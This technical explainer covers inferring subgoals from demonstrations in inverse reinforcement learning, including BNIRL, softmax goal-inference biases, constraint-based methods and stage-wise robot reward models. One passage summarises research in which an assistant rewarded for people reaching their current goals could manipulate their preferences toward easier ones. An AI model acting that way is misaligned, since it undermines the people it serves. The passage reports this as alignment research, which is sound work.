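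People might choose a good site for a bus stop without planning their routes through it, so the next two experiments did not mention bus stops. Ten participants named the locations on the shortest path between two points, in any order they liked, and they strongly tended to name the bottleneck first. Another 21 judged whether a given location lay on the shortest path, and they gave correct answers faster when it was at the boundary between the two clusters. Both results suggest that people think of the bottleneck before they fill in the other steps.

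The fourth experiment used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves discs between pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Its positions fall into three regions, one for each peg that can hold the largest disc. Solway and colleagues gave 35 people problems with two equally short solutions, one that crossed one boundary between regions and one that crossed two. Seventeen people mostly used the solution with one crossing, and seven mostly used the other. If people had no preference, a split at least this uneven in the predicted direction would occur about 3% of the time. This is weaker evidence than the bus-stop experiment provides, but it is more relevant to IRL because the preference appears in people's moves.

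Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, tested a wider range of layouts. Their theory is that people choose subgoals that keep both the route and the planning short. For example, someone going from work to the post office may first head for a familiar café because the rest of the route is easy to work out from there. The researchers drew 30 layouts at random from a set of 1,676, each with eight locations. Participants practised moving around one layout and then answered questions about ten journeys, including "what location would you set as a subgoal?" Those with no subgoal in mind could click on the destination. Of the 952 people who finished, 806 navigated well enough to be included in the analysis.

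Betweenness centrality, which measures how often a location lies on the shortest paths between other locations, best predicted participants' answers. A version of the planning-cost theory made very similar predictions and came second. Participants who named subgoals more often tended to take shorter paths, although the correlation was modest (r = −0.29).

Correa and colleagues also compared the answers with the routes the same people had taken earlier. They considered only journeys where the participant had taken one of several shortest routes. The route passed through the subgoal the participant later named 75.4% of the time, compared with the 70.5% expected if people had chosen at random among the shortest routes. The difference is statistically reliable but small, about a sixth of the possible improvement over chance.

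This figure could understate the connection, because participants answered the questions minutes after travelling the routes and were still learning the layout when they travelled. But the instructions during navigation suggested that "it might be helpful to set subgoals", so the experiment provides little evidence of how often people would do so without encouragement. Most of the evidence about which subgoals people used is also self-reported.

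Other methods have produced similar evidence. *Gaze dynamics prior to navigation support hierarchical planning* describes a neuroimaging study in which people planned routes in a virtual subway network. The results suggested that they organised their plans around the network's lines and stations.

The evidence that people can plan through subgoals, and often do, is fairly good, but it gives much less support to the claim that an observer can infer those subgoals from someone's path. The 70.5% chance level in Correa and colleagues' experiment is high because useful subgoals lie on so many of the shortest routes. Someone who walks through a doorway may have planned to reach the doorway first, but they would probably have gone through it without that plan.

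### Means and final aims

The researchers set the destination in all of the route-planning experiments above, so the participants' subgoals were only means of getting there. A place can be useful as a means without being otherwise attractive. *A space of goals* gives the example of "aiming off", a mountaineering technique in which a walker deliberately heads to one side of the destination. Someone looking for a footbridge in fog might aim well upstream of it, so they know to turn downstream when they reach the river. A subgoal method could reasonably put a positive reward on that stretch of the bank, but the walker wants to reach it only as a way to find the bridge.

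The difference matters when circumstances change. Suppose an expert walks six steps to a door and then four more to a desk behind it. Another route to the desk avoids the door but takes 14 steps. The desk has a reward of 1, the run ends there, and γ = 0.9. While the door is open, the route through it is worth 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35, and the other route is worth 0.9¹⁴ ≈ 0.23. An observer who divides the walk finds two subgoals, the door and the desk.

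Suppose someone now locks the door. An expert who knows this has no reason to walk to it and takes the 14-step route. But a single-goal reward of 1 at the door still has a value of 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53 at the starting point, because that value does not depend on whether the door opens. Michini and How suggest that a learner could follow the inferred subgoals as waypoints in the order the expert visited them, but a robot that did so would walk to the locked door.

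If the expert was going to the door for its own sake, for example to inspect it, the robot would be right. Recordings from days when the door was open cannot show whether this was the reason, because the expert goes to the door and then to the desk in either case. A recording from a day when the expert knew the door was locked would be much more informative.

The expert may also change its final aim. It might set off for the desk, lose interest in working and go home. The recording again shows a walk towards one place and then another, and a subgoal method can describe it in the same way as a planned visit to both. Šošić and colleagues distinguish agents with a fixed objective from agents whose intentions change over time, but that distinction doesn't separate a changed aim from a planned visit either. By their definition, an intention changes whenever the current reward does, whether the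 agent has completed one step of a plan or abandoned the plan.

An assistant would have to respond differently in each case. If the door is only a means, a shortcut that avoids it is helpful. If the expert wants to visit the door, the same shortcut makes them miss it. If the expert has given up on the desk, help in reaching either the door or the desk is a nuisance.

A change of final aim raises the harder question of whether the assistant should serve the person's earlier wishes or their later ones. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this with a version of the MDP in which a person's reward function can change and an AI system's actions can affect how it changes. They argue that training a system as though preferences were fixed may reward it for influencing people's preferences in ways those people would not want.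 For example, an assistant rewarded whenever someone reaches their current goal could do well by persuading them to want something easier. They compare eight definitions of what such a system should aim for and find that each either allows undesirable influence or makes the system too cautious.

A fixed reward function can formally cover these cases if the state includes the person's current preferences. But somebody must still decide how much reward the assistant should get for bringing a person to a desk they no longer want to reach, which is the original question in another form.

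A better reply is that many apparent changes of preference are only steps in a plan. The walker who reaches (19, 9) and turns towards (10, 17) has not changed preferences, so an assistant does not need to choose between the walker's earlier and later wishes at each turn. But an assistant that applied this reply too widely would mistake real changes of preference for steps in a plan. After watching the expert set off for the desk, lose interest and go home, it might conclude that the expert likes to walk towards the desk before going home, and suggest the same detour the next evening.

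## Single-goal rewards as building blocks

Subgoal methods represent every subgoal in the same way, whether it is a step in a plan or a final aim. The single-goal reward for a state g is

R_g(s) = C if s = g, and 0 otherwise

where C is a positive constant. When the walker on the grid is heading for (19, 9), that square has a reward of C and the other 399 squares have none. Michini and How call g a state subgoal.

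They also define a feature subgoal, which is a set of states. Let Φ(s) be a list of whole numbers that describes state s. For any list f, the feature subgoal contains every state with that description:

g(f) = {s : Φ(s) = f}

A feature subgoal is a set of states with the same feature values. The reward is C in the set and 0 outside it. Suppose the only feature is the distance from (10, 17), counted in horizontal and vertical steps. If there are no walls nearby, the value 3 defines a ring of 12 squares, and reaching any of them achieves the subgoal. If the feature instead records whether a square is a doorway, one of the subgoals is "any doorway". Adding features makes the sets smaller. Once every state has a unique combination of feature values, feature subgoals are the same as state subgoals.

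### Adding rewards or using them in turn

Any reward function on states is a weighted sum of single-goal rewards, with one term for each state. Adding single-goal rewards therefore can't make a closed loop worthwhile, because no state-only reward function can. A walker who receives the sum of the rewards for (19, 9), (10, 17) and (2, 9) will go to one of the three squares and stay there. If the rewards are given one at a time instead, the walker visits all three squares, because each reward stops counting on arrival.

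Adding equal rewards for x and y gives R_x + R_y, the reward for the set {x, y}, which works like "x or y". A method that puts feature subgoals in sequence can therefore combine this "or" with the "then" of the sequence.

The two also differ in how much new computation they need. Suppose a walker stands in a corridor with one goal three steps to the left and another three steps to the right. Each goal has a reward of 1, the run ends at the first goal reached, and γ = 0.9. If only the left goal counted, stepping left would be worth 0.9³ ≈ 0.73. If only the right goal counted, stepping left would be worth 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, because the walker would have to turn back and would need five steps in total. These values add up to 1.32, but when both goals count, stepping left is worth only 0.73, because the walker can't reach both goals in one run.

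An observer who has stored the Q-values for each single goal cannot add them to get the Q-values for a sum of single-goal rewards, and has to solve the MDP again. The stored Q-values are enough for a sequence of goals, because the probability of each step depends only on the walker's goal at that moment.

### One Q-function for each candidate

This allows BNIRL to solve every single-goal problem in advance. On the walker's grid, each solution is a table of 3,600 Q-values, one for each combination of square and action. The five 15-step demonstrations in Michini and How's six-feature test all start from the same square, so they visit at most 71 different squares and BNIRL needs at most 71 tables.

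In Michini and How's timings, BNIRL spent 15.3 seconds on these tables, so it saved time overall only if the search ran for enough iterations. If all methods needed the same number of iterations, BNIRL would overtake feature matching at the 11th and maximum margin planning at the 16th. Michini's thesis counts 10 iterations for both BNIRL and feature matching on this task, giving totals of 17.4 and 16.9 seconds respectively. He says he chose an example on which the two would take about equally long, so the totals do not show that either is faster in general. He expects BNIRL to do relatively well on short demonstrations that contain many subgoals.

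These timings are mainly of historical interest now, but the reason for using single states still applies. The grid has 400 states, and so 400 possible state subgoals, but it has 79,800 pairs of states and about 10¹²⁰ possible sets, which is too many to solve the MDP for each one in advance. Feature subgoals keep the list manageable by admitting only the sets that the chosen features define, so someone must choose suitable features.

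Even one solution can require too much computation if the state space is very large or continuous. Michini's thesis proposes two approximations. One calculates values only in the parts of the state space that matter for the demonstration, which was about ten times faster than exact planning on large grids. The other replaces the optimal Q-values with an existing controller, a program that can already steer the vehicle to a given point. The quadrotor experiment used the second, and the whole process, from a person's hand movements to the robot's flight, took about ten seconds on a single computer.

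### Can single goals produce every optimal policy?

Šošić and colleagues argue that restricting subgoals to single states does not reduce a method's expressive power, because the method can use as many subgoals as it needs. In a footnote, they say that giving each state its own subgoal can reproduce any rule that assigns an action to each state and is optimal for some reward function. They describe this as intuitive and omit a rigorous proof.

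A proof is easy if actions are deterministic. Suppose the optimal policy takes action a in state s, and a leads to s′. If s′ is the subgoal for s, action a reaches it in one step. An action that leads anywhere else reaches s′ later or never, so with discounting it is strictly worse than a. The same construction works in every other state.

This shows only that subgoals can copy a policy, as a reward on states and actions can.

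If actions have uncertain outcomes, the claim is false. Consider an agent that makes one choice from a starting state:

- Action a leads to x with probability 0.6 and to a dead end with probability 0.4.
- Action b leads to y with probability 0.6 and to the dead end with probability 0.4.
- Action c leads to x or y with probability 0.5 each.

The table shows the probability that each action leads to each candidate goal. The agent can never leave x, y or the dead end, so the best action for a goal is the one most likely to lead there. If x and y both have a reward of 1 and everything else has a reward of 0, action c is the best choice, since it always leads to x or y.

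| Goal | Action a | Action b | Action c | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.6 | 0 | 0.5 | a |
| y | 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | b |
| The dead end | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | a or b |
| The starting state | 0 | 0 | 0 | All equal |
| Either x or y | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | c |

No single goal state makes c strictly best. If the goal is the starting state, c is optimal only because no action helps the agent return there, so all actions tie. If the agent can also wait, c is not optimal even for this goal, because waiting keeps the agent in the starting state.

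Allowing the subgoal to change over time doesn't help either, because there is only one choice to explain. The softmax choice rule also fails, since an expert whose goal is x would choose c at most 39% of the time, whatever the value of β. A β high enough to rule out b also favours a over c. The limit is the same for y and lower for the other single goals. An observer limited to single goals would therefore have to treat an expert who always chooses c as rather erratic.

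The goal set {x, y} solves the problem, provided that some description fits both x and y but not the dead end. People often hedge like this. Someone might walk to a street with several restaurants because at least one of them will probably have a free table. An observer would be wrong to infer that they wanted a particular restaurant and chose a poor route to it.

Goal sets have limits too, because they treat all their members as equally good. Suppose x is still worth 1 but y is worth only 0.5, and the odds are now as follows:

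| Action | Chance of x | Chance of y | Chance of dead end | Expected reward on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| c | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Action c is again the best choice. But a is better for reaching x, and b is better both for reaching y and for reaching either x or y. Sets of goals that include the dead end don't explain c either. To explain c, the observer needs a reward function that gives y some value, but less than x.

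These failures occur when an action is valuable because it can lead to any of several good outcomes. Randomness alone does not cause them. A step on the walker's grid sometimes goes in a neighbouring direction, but the intended square is still the most likely result, so in open ground that square works as a subgoal for the action. Šošić and colleagues' claim is therefore a reasonable approximation for moving around a grid, but not a general theorem.

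### Where the softmax rule puts subgoals

A method may fail to select the right goal even when it is among the candidates. BNIRL uses the softmax choice rule to score how well each candidate explains the recorded actions, and Šošić and colleagues show that this can put subgoals in strange places.

The rule depends on the size of the reward. Doubling C has the same effect as doubling β, so it makes the expert appear more reliable although the task is no easier. The model provides no way to determine which values of β correspond to the same level of care in two different environments. The choice of β matters because it also affects how finely the method divides a demonstration.

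Distance has a similar effect. Suppose a walker in a long corridor takes five steps to the right, and the recording stops. The goal could be the square where the walker now stands, or it could be 15 squares further on. A walker heading for either would take the same five steps, so the recording gives no reason to prefer one. But the softmax rule does prefer one. With a reward of 1 at the goal, where the run ends, and with γ = 0.9, the Q-values of stepping right and left from a distance of T steps are

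Q∗(right) = 0.9ᵀ and Q∗(left) = 0.9ᵀ⁺²

The gap between them is 0.19 × 0.9ᵀ, which shrinks as the goal gets further away. At β = 10, the five steps have a probability of about 0.33 if the goal is the last square and 0.06 if it is the more distant one. The rule therefore makes the near goal more than five times as plausible, only because discounting leaves little value in walking towards the distant one. This biases inference towards goals at the ends of recordings. Šošić and colleagues accept that an observer might have grounds for favouring nearby goals, but argue that such a preference belongs in the prior.

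Borders and corners attract subgoals for a related reason. A single-goal reward pays out each time the agent is at the goal, so a goal is worth more if the agent can stay there. In a grid where the walker must always move, it can return to a goal in open ground only on every second step. With reliable moves, the value of having arrived is

C + γ²C + γ⁴C + … = C / (1 − γ²)

In a corner, the walker can push against the wall and stay put, for a value of C / (1 − γ). At γ = 0.9, the two values are about 5.3C and 10C. Putting the goal in a corner therefore has almost the same effect as doubling C, and the expert again seems more reliable. Unreliable moves can add to the difference, since a slip near a wall may leave the walker in place.

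Šošić and colleagues tested this on a short walk straight up a noisy grid. They expected likely goals to lie above the walker and close to its line of travel, with the probability falling smoothly to either side. Under the softmax rule, squares along the upper border and in the corners had far more probability than the walk justified. They say the same bias can affect bottlenecks, the places an agent must pass through to get from one region to another. This is a particular problem for subgoal methods because people often do choose doorways and other bottlenecks as subgoals, so a method may identify a correct subgoal because of the bias rather than the demonstrated behaviour.

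Their explanation is that the softmax rule favours any goal that the agent would visit often. This goes slightly too far, because the rule depends only on differences between Q-values, so frequent visits create a bias only if they widen those differences. As an extreme case, they describe a world in which the agent always ends up in the same terminal state, whatever it does, and say that the rule would rate that state highly as a subgoal. In fact, if actions have no effect on what happens, they all have the same Q-value for that goal. The softmax rule then gives them equal probabilities, so the terminal state explains the behaviour no better than chance.

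### Normalising the Q-values

To correct these faults, Šošić and colleagues look for a rule that gives the same probabilities when the reward function R is replaced by xR + y, where x is any positive number and y is any constant. This change turns each Q-value into

x Q∗(s, a) + y / (1 − γ)

Subtracting the lowest Q-value in the state removes the second term. Dividing by the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values then removes x. The result is the normalised Q-value:

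Q•(s, a) = [Q∗(s, a) − min Q∗(s, b)] / [max Q∗(s, b) − min Q∗(s, b)]

Here the minimum and maximum run over all actions b. The best action in each state scores 1 and the worst scores 0. If all actions have the same Q-value, they all get the same arbitrary score. The choice rule is otherwise unchanged:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(β Q•(s, a))

β now has the same meaning in every state. At β = ln 9 ≈ 2.2, the best action is nine times as likely as the worst wherever the two differ. In the corridor, stepping right scores 1 and stepping left scores 0 at any distance from the goal, so each step right has a probability of 0.9. The five steps together have a probability of 0.59 under either goal, which removes the bias towards the end of the recording.

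The correction also worked much as intended in the grid. The likely goals now extended along the line of the walk, and the excess at borders and corners was smaller. In a version with extra walls, the method gave high probability to every square in three corridors, because a goal in any of those squares would explain the recorded steps equally well. But the short walk had no independently known goal, so Šošić and colleagues judged these results by where they thought the goals should be. They also say that the faults matter less for predicting actions than for locating subgoals. Someone who only wants to predict the next step may not need the correction.

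They are mistaken in claiming that, under the softmax rule, adding a constant reward to every state causes the same problem as changing C. The constant raises all the Q-values in a state by the same amount, which cancels when the rule divides by the sum over actions. Only the division in the normalised formula changes the probabilities, so the new rule is equivalent to the old one with β replaced, for each state and goal, by β divided by the gap between the best and worst actions' Q-values.

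Normalisation discards the size of the gap between Q-values, which can be informative. Suppose an expert chooses between routes of 100 and 101 steps, with γ = 0.99. The Q-values are about 0.366 and 0.362, and most people would hardly care which route they took. After normalisation, the routes score 1 and 0, as they would if the longer one never reached the goal. At β = ln 9, the model gives the shorter route a probability of 90%, and it may add another subgoal to explain a harmless choice of the longer one.

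The worst action can also distort comparisons between the others. At the fork used earlier to illustrate the softmax rule, the left and right paths had Q-values of 0.81 and 0.656. If these are the only options, they score 1 and 0, so at β = ln 9 the expert is nine times as likely to go left. If we add a trapdoor from which the goal is unreachable, the trapdoor scores 0 and the right path's score rises to 0.81. The expert is then only about 1.5 times as likely to go left as right, although neither path has changed and the expert has no reason to use the trapdoor. The ordinary softmax rule would leave the odds between left and right unchanged.

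Normalisation is therefore better seen as a different assumption about experts than as a pure correction. Under the softmax rule, experts take more care when more is at stake. This is often plausible, but the rule measures the stakes in discounted reward and so underestimates how much people care about distant goals. The normalised rule removes that error by leaving the stakes out altogether.

### Denser rewards and local constraints

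A more flexible option is to give each segment of behaviour a full reward function. Šošić and colleagues describe a 2015 model by Ranchod and colleagues that does this and also lets different demonstrations share skills. A segment's reward function could make y worth half as much as x, which would explain the compromise that no goal set could. But the method must run IRL repeatedly within each round of sampling, which Šošić and colleagues consider its main drawback. The results can't be computed in advance and stored in a table, because there is no finite list of dense reward functions.

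Dense rewards also bring back the ambiguity of ordinary IRL and make it worse, because each segment contains only part of the data and a dense reward has many more parameters to estimate than the location of a single goal.

*Inferring Task Goals and Constraints using Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Noseworthy and colleagues, 2019) keeps the simple goals and adds restrictions on how the agent may reach them. Its method, CBN-IRL, describes each segment of a demonstration with a subgoal and possibly constraints that apply only during that segment. For example, a robot passing a clamp along a pipe must keep the clamp aligned with the pipe, but it can hold the clamp at any angle before it reaches the pipe.

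A constraint requires a feature of the state to stay within a fixed distance of its average during the segment:

| feature − average | ≤ ζ

The method sets the probability of moving to any forbidden state to zero and rescales the remaining transition probabilities so that they add up to 1. A constraint therefore changes which moves are possible rather than their rewards. To keep the search manageable, the method gives each segment either all the constraints that its data support or none of them. It can then calculate Q-values in advance for combinations of goals and constraints, though it needs a longer list of them than BNIRL does.

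The main test used one demonstration of a clamp moving along a straight pipe. Each method had to repeat the task from 100 random starting positions, first with a straight pipe and then with three pipes that were not in the demonstration. Park and colleagues ran the two subgoal methods with a low and a high setting for the number of subgoals. The table gives the number of successes for each method and setting.

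| Method | Straight | 90° bend | 180° bend | Several bends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward function designed by hand | 100 | 100 | 16 | 0 |
| Maximum entropy IRL | 99 | 100 | 39 | 0 |
| BNIRL, with 3 or 17 subgoals | 100, 100 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| CBN-IRL, with 2 or 8 subgoals | 100, 100 | 100, 100 | 97, 98 | 95, 98 |

Subgoals alone did worse on the new pipes than a single reward function. Adding more subgoals made no difference, understandably, since points along a straight pipe don't describe the path along a bent one. But "stay aligned with the pipe" still applies when the pipe changes shape. This is a serious limitation of single-goal rewards for transferring a skill, even though they reproduced the original demonstration well.

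The comparison gives constraints some advantages. The features included the clamp's distance from the centre of the pipe, its angle relative to the pipe and whether the two were in collision, so the right quantities to constrain were already available. Park and colleagues also chose ζ by trial, to make the results resemble the demonstrations. Constraints still did better in their simpler navigation tests. In 1,000 randomly shaped winding passages, CBN-IRL's paths were on average closer to the desired path than BNIRL's, whether BNIRL used 2 subgoals or 16. The constraints supplied missing information that BNIRL could not have gained from more subgoals.

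### Stage-wise rewards for robots

Recent work on robots divides long tasks differently. A robot that learns by trial and error needs frequent feedback, but a single-goal reward at the end of a task gives none until the robot succeeds. *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (2025) proposes REDS to address this problem. REDS learns rewards from videos with each frame labelled by subtask, and from a written instruction for each subtask. Prewritten code labelled the frames in one set of experiments, and human annotators labelled them in another.

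The next step was to measure progress within each stage. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SARM*, wanted a robot to fold T-shirts, a task whose length varies a great deal. They point out that if progress means the fraction of the recording that has passed, the same fully flattened shirt can score anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. Their annotators instead marked where each stage began and ended. The progress label for a frame in stage k is

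progress = (total share of earlier stages) + (share of stage k) × (fraction of stage k completed)

where a stage's share is the average proportion of the task that it takes across all demonstrations. If flattening usually takes half the time and the first fold takes 30%, a frame halfway through the first fold scores 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.65, however long this particular person spent flattening the shirt. One neural network learns to recognise the stage from camera images, and another estimates progress within it.

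On new demonstrations, SARM's mean squared error was 0.009, compared with 0.036 for REDS and 0.019 for ReWiND, a method without explicit stages. SARM also correctly classified 35 of 36 attempts by a robot, compared with 27 for each of the other two. Chen and colleagues then used SARM's progress estimates to give more weight to the parts of demonstrations that made progress. A robot trained on the reweighted data folded shirts successfully 83% of the time when they started flat and 67% when they started crumpled, compared with 8% and 0% for ordinary imitation. These large improvements show the value of reweighting the data with a good progress estimate, but they don't isolate the contribution of the stages.

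Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SARM2*, replaced task-specific stages with 21 basic types of action, such as pouring and pulling, plus a category for everything else. These 21 types covered over 90% of the time in 200 hours of recordings from 100 tasks, so one model could serve many tasks. The model's mean squared error across ten test tasks was 0.020, rising to 0.034 without the part that recognises stages. Further practice guided by SARM2's rewards raised a robot's success rate from 58% to 100% at folding shorts and from 50% to 90% at cleaning a whiteboard. It also worked better than practice rewarded only for overall success.

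These systems support the idea that long tasks are easier to learn in parts, but their rewards mean something different from those in IRL. A single-goal reward is a hypothesis about what the expert wants, while SARM's score estimates how much of the task is complete. Its labels rise steadily with time within each stage, so if the demonstrator pauses halfway through a fold, the label still goes up, although the shirt hasn't moved and the demonstrator presumably didn't want to pause. That may be harmless in a training signal for folding shirts, but it would describe the demonstrator's intentions poorly.

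The current image also may not show whether the robot has completed the earlier stages. *RoboLongR* (2026) therefore trains its reward model on the order of the stages and gives it a memory of what has happened so far, much as the walker's augmented state records the last place visited. It also compares the model's scores with the final outcomes of the robot's attempts, and corrects the reward when failures repeatedly receive high scores.

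REDS and SARM rely on annotators or prewritten code to mark the stages in their training data. BNIRL has no such labels, so it must infer the boundaries and the goals together, and an error in one can cause an error in the other.

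## Dividing demonstrations by trajectory, by place and by moment

The designer of a method that works without labels must choose whether to infer one goal for each trajectory (a single demonstration from start to finish), one for each place or one for each moment. The table compares these choices for five 15-step demonstrations on the walker's 400-square grid, assuming that every goal is a reward on squares.

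| What has its own goal | Labels to infer | Gives a reason to keep going round a loop | Gives a reason to leave a crossing differently the second time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each trajectory | 5 | No | No |
| Each square | 400 | Yes | No |
| Each recorded step | 75 | Yes | Yes |

Giving each step its own goal allows the most kinds of behaviour, but it leaves very little evidence for identifying each goal. Suppose every action in a 50-step trajectory is 1.2 times as likely under goal A as under goal B. If the whole trajectory has one goal, A is 1.2⁵⁰, or about 9,100, times as plausible as B. If each step has its own goal, the odds in favour of A at each step are only 1.2 to 1, unless the method also uses neighbouring steps.

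### Whole trajectories

Sorting whole trajectories into groups makes sense when the data come from several people who want different things. According to Šošić and colleagues, *Apprenticeship Learning about Multiple Intentions* (Babeş-Vroman et al., 2011) does this with expectation-maximisation. Given a reward function for each group, the procedure calculates the probability that each trajectory belongs to each group. It then refits each group's reward function, giving more weight to the trajectories that are more likely to belong to that group, and repeats both steps.

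For example, suppose two groups are equally large, and a trajectory has probability 0.02 under the first group's reward function and 0.005 under the second's. The trajectory belongs to the first group with probability 0.8, so it counts four times as much towards that group's new reward function as towards the second's.

The user must choose the number of groups in advance. Choi and Kim (2012), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, removed this requirement with a model that sets no upper limit on the number of intentions.

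Both methods put two trajectories in the same group if the same reward function would make both of them likely. *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2026) presents CoMI-IRL, which instead groups trajectories that look alike and only then infers a reward function for each group.

CoMI-IRL compares trajectories using a transformer, a type of neural network that can relate distant parts of a sequence. The transformer summarises each trajectory as a list of numbers and is trained without rewards or goal labels. During training, it processes every trajectory twice, with different parts randomly switched off each time. Training makes the two summaries of the same trajectory more alike and the summaries of different trajectories less alike. It also makes the summary of a short segment resemble that of the whole trajectory.

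CoMI-IRL then links each trajectory to the ones with the most similar summaries. If this produces separate sets with no links between them, each set becomes a group. Otherwise, an algorithm groups trajectories that have many strong links to each other and few to the rest. Finally, an ordinary single-reward method learns a reward function for each group.

Mone and colleagues tested this on five simulated robots. For each robot, they trained three or six policies with different targets or different movements, and recorded 100 demonstrations of each policy. The table shows how well the groups matched the policies that produced the demonstrations, where 1 is a perfect match. Ess-InfoGAIL, the main competitor, learns groups and rewards together. K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, was run without the learned summaries. Both competitors were given the correct number of groups, and Ess-InfoGAIL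 was also given some labelled examples.

| Robot | Policies | CoMI-IRL | Ess-InfoGAIL | K-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 6 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| Pusher | 6 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Walker | 3 | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Hopper | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| HalfCheetah | 3 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.71 |

CoMI-IRL did at least as well as its competitors on every robot without being given the number of groups. Not needing this number is an advantage, because Ess-InfoGAIL's score on Pusher fell from 0.90 to 0.74 when it was set to three groups and to 0.62 when it was set to twelve. But k-means also sorted the Pusher and Hopper data perfectly, so the results on those two robots provide no evidence that the learned summaries are necessary.

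The Reacher result is the most relevant to inferring goals. Reacher is an arm with two joints that must bring its tip to one of six targets. CoMI-IRL divided the demonstrations into twelve groups, two for each target, according to which way the elbow bent. For one target, the average elbow angle was about −53° in one group and 112° in the other. Mone and colleagues regard this as a success because the method found a real difference and a user could now choose how the arm reaches.

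It is less successful as an account of the arm's goals, because the true reward depended only on the tip's distance from the target. The method over-segmented the demonstrations, meaning that it found more goals than the arm had. This also affected the inferred rewards. Mone and colleagues measured their distance from the true reward on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 is perfect agreement. The better version of CoMI-IRL averaged 0.71, which is worse than Ess-InfoGAIL's 0.62 with six groups. Combining the two reward functions for each target, by taking the higher of the two rewards, reduced the distance to 0.54, but this requires knowing which groups have the same target.

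A further test added new kinds of behaviour after the initial training. CoMI-IRL again found twelve groups for Reacher and found the correct six for Pusher, but it found four or five for each of the three robots that had only three kinds of movement. Similar behaviour is therefore useful evidence of a shared goal, but people with the same goal can behave differently. The method also keeps each trajectory whole, so it would fit a single reward function to the walker's entire loop.

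### One subgoal for each place

A method can divide a single demonstration by assigning a subgoal to each place. On the walker's loop, every square on the way from (10, 1) to (19, 9) can have (19, 9) as its subgoal, and every square on the next leg can have (10, 17). Each corner's subgoal is the next corner, so the walker always has a reason to keep going. The proof about closed loops doesn't apply, because the reward function is different on each leg.

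Because each square has only one subgoal, the resulting policy is stationary. This suits an expert with a fixed objective, but not a walker who stops after one lap or leaves a crossing in a different direction the second time.

BNIRL removes this restriction by assigning a subgoal to each moment. It can give the same square different subgoals on different visits, even if the expert has a fixed objective and no reason to act differently. Šošić and colleagues therefore argue that BNIRL isn't particularly well suited to experts with a fixed objective or to those whose goals change. It uses neither the consistency of a fixed policy nor the order of events, which could help it recognise a change of goal.

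### How BNIRL assigns steps to subgoals

BNIRL's prior over groupings, the Chinese restaurant process, takes its name from an imaginary restaurant with an unlimited number of tables. Customers arrive one at a time and choose where to sit. In BNIRL, the customers are recorded steps and each table has a subgoal. If n_j of the earlier steps are in group j, then

P(step i joins group j) = n_j / (i − 1 + η)

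P(step i starts a new group) = η / (i − 1 + η)

A higher concentration η makes new groups more likely. With η = 1, the expected number of groups under the prior is about 4.7 for 60 steps and about 7.0 for 600. Recording the same walk ten times as often therefore raises the expected number of subgoals before any of the walker's actions are considered, which is slightly odd.

Under these formulas, the order of the steps does not affect the probability of a grouping, a property called exchangeability. Suppose η = 1 and there are three steps. If the first two are in group A and the third is in group B, the probability is 1 × 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. If the middle step is in B and the other two are in A, the probability is also 1 × 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6.

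After choosing a group, the expert acts according to the softmax choice rule for that group's subgoal. Let z_i be the group of step i, let g_j be the subgoal of group j, and suppose there are K groups. The joint probability of the actions, groups and subgoals is

P(a, z, g | s) = P(z) × P(g₁) × … × P(g_K) × P(a₁ | s₁, g_z₁) × … × P(a_N | s_N, g_z_N)

P(z) is the restaurant prior. The P(g_j) terms give the prior probability of each subgoal, and the remaining terms measure how well the subgoals explain the actions. If the expert visited 60 different squares and each is equally likely to be a subgoal, each extra group adds a factor of 1/60. A fourth subgoal is therefore worth adding only if four subgoals explain the actions much better than three do.

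Šošić and colleagues point out that this models only the actions, given the states, although Michini and How present it as a model of the whole record of states and actions. The model does not describe how likely the expert was to be in a particular place, which will matter for prediction.

BNIRL's Gibbs sampling starts with every step in one group and then repeatedly redraws the labels and the subgoals.

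To redraw the label of one step, BNIRL multiplies the number of other steps in each group by the probability of the recorded action under that group's subgoal. For a possible new group, it draws a subgoal from the prior and uses η in place of the number of steps. Because order doesn't matter, it can treat any step as if it had arrived last.

For example, suppose there are four other steps, three in group A and one in group B, and η = 1. The recorded action has probability 0.7 under A's subgoal, 0.1 under B's and 0.2 under the newly drawn subgoal.

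| Choice | Prior weight | Probability of the action | Product | Probability of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 3 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 0.875 |
| Group B | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.042 |
| New group | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.083 |

The products add up to 2.4, and dividing each by 2.4 gives the last column. BNIRL then picks a group at random with these probabilities. The step will probably join A, which is larger and explains the action better. A's size would also help it with ambiguous steps, since B would have to make the action three times as likely as A does for the two groups to be equally probable. The calculation does not depend on which groups the steps immediately before and after this one belong to.

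To redraw a group's subgoal, BNIRL scores each candidate by how well it explains all the steps in the group:

P(g_j | everything else) ∝ P(g_j) × the product of P(a_i | s_i, g_j) over the steps in group j

The formula in the 2012 paper has a sum over the steps here, but the model treats the actions as independent once the subgoal is known, so their probabilities must be multiplied. Šošić and colleagues use a product in the corresponding formula.

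Adding the probabilities instead of multiplying them can change which candidate is preferred. Suppose a group has three steps. One candidate gives each action a probability of 0.6, while another gives two of them 0.95 and the third only 0.01. The sums are 1.80 and 1.91, which slightly favour the second candidate even though it makes one action almost impossible. The products are 0.216 and 0.009, which make the first candidate about 24 times as likely. With a sum, more steps would hardly help to distinguish between candidates, so the good results Michini and How report suggest that the mistake is only in the printed formula.

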